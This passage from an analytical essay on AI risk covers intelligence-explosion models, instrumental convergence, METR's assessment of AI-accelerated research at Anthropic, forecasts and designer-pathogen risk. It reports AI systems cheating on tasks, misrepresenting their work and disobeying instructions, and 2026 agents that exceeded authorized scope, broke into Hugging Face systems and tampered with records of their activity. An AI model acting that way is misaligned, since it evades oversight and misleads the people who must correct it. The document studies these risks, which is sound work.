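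He uses recent data to estimate returns of 1.07 on efficiency and 3.45 on capability. Doubling research thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up. He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span published evidence about past AI development. Better data would help most with the rate of efficiency progress, which alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

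### Limits on computing power and time

None of these calculations includes the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. If that works well enough, a software explosion is possible on a fixed stock of chips, but otherwise millions of automated researchers would have to wait for time on the same machines.

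Whitfill and Wu compared spending on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing became cheaper relative to wages, the firms used much more of it per researcher, which suggests that each can replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily this happens, was 2.58, and any value above 1 makes an intelligence explosion possible. But researchers may have to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was about zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

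The data can't show which version is right. They cover only 27 firm-years, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better figures, assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might get better at it.

The last row of the table adds a bottleneck that stops research from going faster than ten times its starting rate. Early progress is the same as in the row above, but once research reaches that limit, each doubling soon takes twice as long as the one before. Capability still rises 181-fold, but this takes six and a half years instead of less than three. A shortage of computing power could therefore turn an explosion into a burst followed by a slowdown. The burst alone might be dangerous, and in practice companies would keep buying chips,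 which would raise the limit.

Each cycle of self-improvement also takes time. Long training runs now last three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proved that however much each cycle adds, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date unless the time per cycle shrinks toward zero. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of its current value. With six-month cycles, it grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in two years, but it never becomes infinite. Ord's result is a strong reason to doubt a literal singularity. It is much less reassuring about safety, since people could lose control of AI long before its capability became infinite.

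Progress could also be uneven. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own attempts and quickly check whether they work, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will far surpass people in a few fields long before it surpasses them in general, which would give society more time to respond.

### Goals nobody intended

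The second step, from superhuman AI to catastrophe, needs further premises, because a superhuman AI that did what people wanted would not be a catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People can't specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may end up with a goal they did not intend. Staying in operation and acquiring resources will probably help it achieve that goal, whatever it is. When people notice the problem and try to correct the system, it resists, and if it has become far more intelligent than they are, it succeeds. The argument requires all of these premises to be true, so its conclusion is less certain than any one of them.

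Small failures of the first kind are common in experiments. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for leaving as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The researchers had rewarded the wrong thing. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned a goal that matched the right one only under its training conditions.

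Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that such errors happen but argues that none is nearly large enough for the argument to work. An AI that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The well-known examples involve simple agents pursuing a score, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and usually understand what people mean. He tested this with a scenario from computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors in order to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for the right reasons.

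His test shows that the model knew the right answer to a question, but not that it would act on that knowledge during a long task. Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and a lack of understanding probably doesn't explain all of this behavior. Still, Thorstad is right that cheating on a task is far from being indifferent to human survival. Nobody has shown that greater capability will lead from one to the other, or that better training will prevent it.

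### Power as a means to other goals

The instrumental convergence thesis is the idea that some aims are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed after being switched off. Bostrom inferred that many different intelligent agents would probably pursue such aims. If he is right, an AI could be dangerous to people even if it isn't hostile to them.

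In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically that, in general, most ways of assigning rewards favor choices that keep more options open over shutting down, which leaves none. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down or go through a door that leads to two rooms and stay in whichever it prefers. If the three outcomes are given the values 1, 2 and 3, the best outcome is behind the door in four of the six possible orders. With ten rooms, it would be behind the door in ten cases out of eleven.

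Thorstad objects that an agent's values aren't assigned at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, but we can't infer from this how likely he was to become a robber. Training, like upbringing, makes some values far more probable than others. He also shows that designers could use the theorem to their advantage by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Either this result is believable and the danger has an easy fix, or the counting is a poor guide to behavior.

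This seems to me decisive against using the theorem as a forecast.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To threaten humanity's future, an AI would have to want power so much that it was willing to permanently disempower everyone else, and the claim that an AI would go this far is much stronger than the claim that it would find power useful.

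Defenders of instrumental convergence can give up the theorem and keep a more modest argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version Thorstad quotes, claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. Companies also have a reason to build AI that can complete long and difficult projects, and resources and uninterrupted operation are useful for such projects. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank, so the risk depends on whether training gives AI equally firm values. Instrumental convergence is then a reason to worry about badly trained AI, but gives little reason to think that capable AI is dangerous however people train it. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the stronger thesis, not that he has shown it to be false.

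### Losing the ability to correct AI

People correct most faulty technology after it fails. An intelligence explosion would make that harder. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to spot problems and would gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI with unwanted goals could also build those goals into its successors. Ord adds that larger jumps in capability between successive models would leave society little opportunity to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

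Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. Human staff could read only a tiny fraction of what so many AI researchers produced, so they would have to rely on other AI to check the work, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

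Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI methods, thinks people can manage these dangers. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to reconstruct his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In their reconstruction, LeCun expects developers to improve AI gradually and find countermeasures as they go, as people have with earlier technologies. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so no one would keep a decisive lead. If an AI tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant would block the attempt, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

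Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who appeared on the same podcast, answers that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. He compares controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software that never had a fault. That standard is too high, since imperfect software can still be safe if people catch its faults before they do irreversible harm. But catching faults takes time, and LeCun's countermeasures depend on having that time. If r is below 1, LeCun's picture of gradual development looks reasonable. If AI progress speeds up tenfold, the countermeasures have to speed up too, including any that depend on slow human institutions.

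Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. Better evidence could, in principle, narrow both disagreements.

Some evidence of this risk came in 2026, when AI agents from several developers acted outside their authorized scope during security tests. In one case, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their own activity. The incidents show that capable agents can break through limits their developers relied on, and can do so together, but not that the agents had a lasting desire for power or that people had permanently lost the ability to stop them.

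Even losing control of AI would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several senses of "disempowerment" and argues that many of them fall well short of one. For example, AI might make most economic decisions while people could still take back that role.

### Misuse and concentrated power

An AI that obeyed its users perfectly could still contribute to a catastrophe if some users wanted to cause one. Swoboda and colleagues treat accidents and misuse as a separate route to extinction that requires neither unintended goals nor superintelligence. The main worry is that AI will give more people the expert knowledge needed for weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones.

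Defenders would have AI too, and they might keep pace with attackers on computer networks. Chan and colleagues expect defense to be harder where it depends on physical work, such as manufacturing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people. An intelligence explosion could also produce dangerous abilities before anyone had built safeguards against them. But most misuse would fall far short of extinction, so misuse is more plausible as a global catastrophic risk than as an existential one.

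A government, a company or a small group could concentrate power simply by getting far ahead in AI. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but a ruler with capable enough machines would need fewer of them. That could make a permanent world tyranny, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe, easier to establish and maintain.

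A developer of self-enhancing AI could pull far ahead even though technology spreads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available AI models are only about four months behind the best private ones. If progress were ten times faster, however, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Followers might speed up too and close the gap, but a leader that kept its best systems secret could make that difficult.

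Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. Giving everyone access to the most capable AI would prevent a monopoly but also equip people who want to cause mass death. Strict control over AI research might prevent that, but Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow down every company except one it favored.

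## Whether self-enhancing AI belongs to the near future

People who say that self-enhancing AI belongs to the near future may mean that self-enhancement has begun, because AI already does some of the work of improving AI. They may also mean that a self-sustaining loop will arrive soon, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers added no more researchers or chips. Or they may mean that governments and companies should plan for such a loop now, even if it arrives late. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could use AI for most of its research and still see progress slow down, and a loop that was twenty years away might still justify some preparation today.

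The usual term, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), does not distinguish between these claims. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, explained in a July note that some people use it for any case in which AI helps improve AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to The Random Archivist in the personal newsletter *2027*. He was describing researchers and models working together, which fits only the weakest of these meanings.

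Fast progress is also easy to confuse with self-reinforcing progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number that must exceed 1 for gains to compound, as must the returns to research effort (r) discussed above. In the simplest version of its model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing this number.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI can do on its own is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. METR timed experts on software and research tasks that took between one second and 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from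 the logarithm of the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months.

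Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, at "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two working days, not that it can work unattended for 16 hours.

Any date derived from the trend now depends on an unmeasured stretch of the curve. Getting from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each and about four years at seven months each. Extrapolating from tasks that a computer can grade may also be a mistake. METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that all the original tasks involved software or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. That matters less for AI research,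 most of which is software work, than for other jobs. But real research also involves unclear goals and results that a computer can't grade.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is large and growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found that real work is messier and that AI manages much shorter tasks there. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the best-known forecasts would predict. His comparison covers four months and uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, but it is still a strong reason not to assume that AI can take on research projects as long as its benchmark horizon.

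### What the companies report

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's index of AI-led research, which measures the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Over a longer period, the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits to more than 80%. Anthropic devised the index and used its own models to rate the work, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact level.

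AI's share of research work also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people have to check AI's work.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its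 own development?*.

Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic has compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for the models of 2025. This is evidence of some research judgment, though picking the next step in someone else's project is easier than finding a project worth doing.

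Outside researchers ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues also read the full records of the agents' work and found that the agents sometimes violated instructions and kept failing in similar ways.

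Two papers are too few to establish a failure rate, and the agents used general-purpose software not tailored to the task. Other researchers built an automated system specifically to produce papers, and one of its papers was accepted at a conference workshop, where standards are lower. Still, the study tests whether an expert would accept the result, which most benchmarks do not. Its findings fit the companies' own accounts, in which AI does much of the work and people still decide what is worth doing and whether it succeeded.

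### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The central figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for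 training was not the cause. It was much less confident in its estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Estimates had been rising before METR's report. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, in its technical report on its model Claude Opus 5.5, and so did not claim a sustained doubling. A similar report on Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest unreleased models, so a few recent scores strongly influence it.

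Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Its index also favors tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on others.

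In informal polls, employees gave much higher figures, estimating on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount. If engineers write code 12 times as fast but then wait for the same experiments to finish, most of the gain disappears.

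Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

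Despite these problems, the claim that self-enhancement has begun now looks well supported, at least in the sense that AI helps people improve AI. The companies' reports, METR's review and the growing use of AI in research all support it. The size of the effect is much less certain. METR was told that research at Anthropic still advances mainly through people who use AI as an assistant, and that AI working fully on its own plays only a minor role.

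### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace would not show that the loop sustains itself. If AI assistants made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped getting more useful, progress would speed up at first, but diminishing returns would slow it down again.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how much each gain in AI has to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. The growth model described earlier asks what happens once AI does all the research, whereas their calculation also applies while people still do much of it. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, and they reason as follows:

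1. AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the computing power. Research effort, which includes both staff and computing, has also roughly tripled each year. A given percentage increase in effort therefore buys about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
2. Past models show that one more point on the index takes about 15% more efficiency.
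3. To keep up the pace after gaining a point, a company therefore needs about 15% more effective research effort. If the better AI supplies more than that by itself, progress accelerates without any extra staff or chips.

They then estimated how much AI has actually raised productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

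This is the most direct published estimate of whether the loop sustains itself, and it indicates that the loop did not over that period. The 9% is probably too high as an average, since it relies on employees' own estimates and assumes that the speed of research depends only on how fast staff work. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing.

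The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study that found efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the first step, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough to sustain the loop. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. In their July note, the two METR researchers among the co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

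An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still use half as much computing power as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI is better at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as making existing software run faster, than at designing new kinds of system. Political opposition could also slow progress. In the United States, local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

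METR looked inside Anthropic for obstacles that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months and saw none in algorithms, computing power or data. It said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. On the present evidence, a self-sustaining loop within a few years is a serious possibility, but nobody has shown that one exists or that one must follow from what AI does now.

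### Forecasts of arrival

Forecasts of self-enhancing AI seem to disagree by decades, partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers to do so. The second is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A third is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

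In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in the group now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

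Lifland and colleagues reached this date in several ways. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they took their earlier model and kept only the runs in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the median was February 2027. They got the 1.7 by taking METR's doubling and removing the part that METR does not attribute to AI. Nearly all of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

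The forecasters' record in 2026 is a reason to take the forecast seriously but also to treat it as tentative. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Since one report differed so much from what their model predicted, the model could be wrong again, in either direction. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had already conceded that forecasting from time horizons has a basic weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

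Others who follow the field closely are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, although he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, make a narrower forecast of AI that can complete AI research projects that take people months.

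Two broader sources give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from the public.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
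| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Below 50% in 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, on "tentative extrapolations" |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
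| Metaculus | July 2026 | First "general AI system", by the site's own criteria | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The last two rows differ from the others partly because they define the milestone differently. AI could automate AI research years before it surpassed nearly all lawyers, doctors and managers, since AI companies have the strongest reasons to automate their own work and the best data for doing so. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures also predate METR's November report. But definitions can't explain the whole difference, because someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and expects it to speed up everything else, can hardly expect the rest to take until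 2050.

In August 2025, a panel that METR consulted estimated the chance that effective computing power, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR's later estimate for Anthropic tracks test scores at one company, so it does not settle whether growth will speed up that much, though it probably makes the 8% look low. According to Mother Jones, even the people most worried about extreme risks from AI generally expect them in a few years, not a few months.

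### The argument from lead time

The case for planning now does not depend on self-enhancing AI arriving in 2027. Chan and colleagues argue that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so they would come too late if work began only after the dangerous AI existed. A law has to be drafted and needs staff to enforce it, and stockpiling medicines requires factories.

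This argument also depends on uncertainty about the date. If safeguards take four years and a self-sustaining loop will certainly not arrive before 2050, work on them could wait until 2046. But someone who sees a 10% chance of arrival within four years and decides to wait accepts a 10% chance that the safeguards will not be ready in time. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. Even the superforecasters gave an 8% chance of an acceleration little more than four years away, so a person can doubt the early forecasts and still have a reason to prepare.

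Delay would be safer if a clear warning were certain, but the events of 2026 suggest otherwise. METR's best-known measure reached its ceiling in the spring. The models that raised METR's estimate to 1.9 finished training between July and October, and none were available to the public. Outsiders learned of the acceleration because Anthropic chose to let METR in, which no law required. Professional forecasters who followed every release had thought such an acceleration very unlikely so soon.

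One objection is that safeguards designed today rest on guesses about systems nobody has built. Developers might reach self-enhancing AI by a method that makes current tests irrelevant, and a rule that defines dangerous AI by the wrong measure could burden harmless systems and miss harmful ones. METR's time horizon, for example, was the leading measure of AI autonomy for about a year, but a law that set its threshold at 100 hours would now depend on a number that METR cannot measure. Premature rules could also delay the benefits of AI, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

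This objection is strong against fixed technical limits, such as a cap on how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period, because someone has to decide now how to measure capability, but it is much weaker against measures that replace guesses with information. Chan and colleagues give these measures priority. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues need the same spending figures to tell whether the loop has crossed their threshold, and they found no public data on the share spent on AI labor.

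Some preparations would also be useful whatever kind of AI arrives. Better defenses against biological attack would help against natural pandemics, and emergency plans for sudden job losses or a breach by AI agents do not depend on how the AI was built. Mowshowitz rejects any plan that works only if self-enhancing AI comes in 2027, and any plan that works only if it comes later. An emergency program that used up its money and political support in a single year would fail this test, while a permanent reporting requirement would pass if regulators could change what companies have to report as the technology changes.

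## Designer pathogens

A designer pathogen is a disease agent that someone has deliberately altered or built, however it gets out. Laboratory accidents can release natural pathogens as well as engineered ones. The 1977 influenza pandemic probably began with a virus that a laboratory had preserved but nobody had engineered. Biological weapons can also use natural pathogens. The Soviet program, the largest known, employed about 9,000 scientists and worked mainly with existing diseases such as smallpox and plague, although it also tried to make them more infectious, more lethal and harder to treat.

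Some researchers alter pathogens for peaceful reasons. In the best-known case, a Dutch team led by Ron Fouchier changed a strain of bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. The US government later commissioned a thousand-page report on the risks and benefits of such work. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the Risks (Part 13)*, notes that the largest casualty figure in the report was 80 million and that it never mentioned existential risk. Eighty million deaths would be a global catastrophe, but that is about 1% of humanity. A deliberately designed pathogen would have to be capable of far greater harm to pose an existential risk.

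### What engineering could change

Natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and a disease that kills people within hours gives them little time to infect anyone else. This limits how deadly a very contagious disease tends to be, though only loosely. Smallpox spread easily and still killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected.

Someone designing a pathogen would not need it to persist for generations, so they could try to combine traits that natural selection would rarely bring together. Evolution also proceeds in small steps and every intermediate form has to survive, while an engineer could in principle skip those forms.

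It is unclear how much designers would gain from being free of the constraints of natural selection. Physics and chemistry may impose some trade-offs, so a change that made a virus deadlier could also make it less stable or less contagious, whether the change was engineered or evolved. The virus would also evolve after release. Variants that spread better would replace the original and might lose any engineered trait that did not help them spread.

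The Soviet program is some evidence that effective biological weapons are hard to develop. Thorstad quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in 20 years the Soviet scientists "got somewhere" but never had a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. However, they had only the biology of the 1970s and 1980s, and an army wants a weapon it can control, which someone trying to cause a pandemic would not need.

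### The steps between an idea and a pandemic

An attacker has to want a pandemic, know what to make, have the practical skill to make it and produce enough of it. The disease then has to spread through a population that is trying to stop it. If a group had a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of these five obstacles, its chance of causing a pandemic would be 1 in 100,000. New technology that removed one obstacle completely would raise that chance to 1 in 10,000.

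In practice, these obstacles are correlated. A state that can hire skilled biologists can probably also pay for production, while a lone attacker who lacks training may fail at several steps for that reason. But states usually have less reason to start a pandemic, since it could kill their own people.

Outsiders most easily underestimate the obstacle of practical skill. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, who described nine factors that keep biological attacks rare. She came away thinking that bioweapons are difficult to make and that near-term AI may change this less than people expect. The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports her view. The cult had several thousand members, some with advanced training in chemistry and biology, and it killed people with nerve gas, but its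 attempt to use anthrax as a weapon failed.

Ord uses the same cult, Aum, to support Joy's worry about wider access, because a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include someone who wants to kill on a huge scale. Thorstad replies that Aum did not seek to destroy humanity. He adds that even a group that did would need the means, and that Ord has not shown that advances in biotechnology will provide them.

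### Sotos's model

The argument from wider access can be put in numbers. The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asked how long a civilization could expect to last once many people were able to end it. Let E be the number of actors with that ability, and P the probability that any one of them uses it in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that civilization survives y years is

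C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time, ln(0.5) ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so

median survival time ≈ ln 2 ÷ (E × P)

With a million actors, each with a yearly probability of one in a billion, E × P is 0.001. The median is about 700 years, but the chance of a catastrophe reaches 1% after ten years and 5% after 51. The table applies the formula to several of Sotos's examples, and its last row adds growth in the number of actors.

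| Actors (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Median survival | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00035 | 990 years | 7% |
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 231 years | 26% |
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 23 years | 95% |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 693 years | 10% |
| 1 million, growing 2% a year | 1 in a billion | 135 years | 27% |

The two actors in the first row are the leaders of the United States and Russia, who Sotos thinks are roughly the only people able to end civilization today. His figure of a million comes from a possible future in which hospitals around the world employ people to program viruses that treat cancer. He also searched a database of medical research and found that almost 180,000 people had each written at least five papers involving genetic techniques over eight years, though he admits that far fewer were engineering organisms.

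The result depends only on the product of E and P, so ten thousand actors, each with a probability of one in ten million, would give the same 700 years. The formula shows how quickly small individual risks add up, but nobody has data on P, so the estimate is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

The assumption that attacks are independent is doubtful, because a war or an ideology could prompt many actors to attack at once. If the same number of attacks came in clusters of ten, the first in each cluster would do all the damage, and the median survival time would be about ten times as long. Uncertainty about whether anyone could build such a pathogen also raises the chance of long survival. If there is a 50% chance that nobody ever could and a 50% chance that E × P is 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is 57%, compared with 37% if E × P were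 certainly 0.001. Sotos writes that variation in P can only shorten survival, which is true of differences between actors but not of uncertainty about a danger common to all of them.

E and P would also change over time. Growth in access shortens survival, as the last row shows, and good defenses lengthen it by reducing E. Sotos doubts that defenses would work, because many attacks may be possible, each needing its own remedy, and because a remedy is useless until billions of people have received it. But he does not account for failed attacks or limited outbreaks, which would probably come well before a successful attack and would lead governments to respond.

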